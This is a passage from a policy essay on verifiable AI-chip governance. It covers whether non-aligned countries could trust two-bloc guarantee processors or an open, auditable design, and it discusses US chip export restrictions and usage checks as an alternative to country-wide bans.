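Most countries belong to neither an American nor a Chinese camp and couldn't make their own guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie argue that these countries could still trust a device with one processor from each bloc, as long as they trust the blocs not to collude. That assumption is reasonable for spying, where the blocs compete, but weaker for restrictions on everyone else, since Washington and Beijing might both want to stop others from getting powerful AI.

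With an open design, universities in these countries could read the RTL, run the tests and look for functions that serve both great powers, which they couldn't do with a pair of closed processors. But few of these countries could image a modern chip themselves, and they might share a single vote on updates.

Some may accept a block anyway because losing access to chips would be worse. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have gained access to computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how exported chips are used could replace bans on whole countries. A Malaysian data centre operator might well prefer a chip whose use can be checked to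 no chip at all. Malaysia's government would have more reason to agree if the block's design were public and the exporter didn't have sole power to change its rules.
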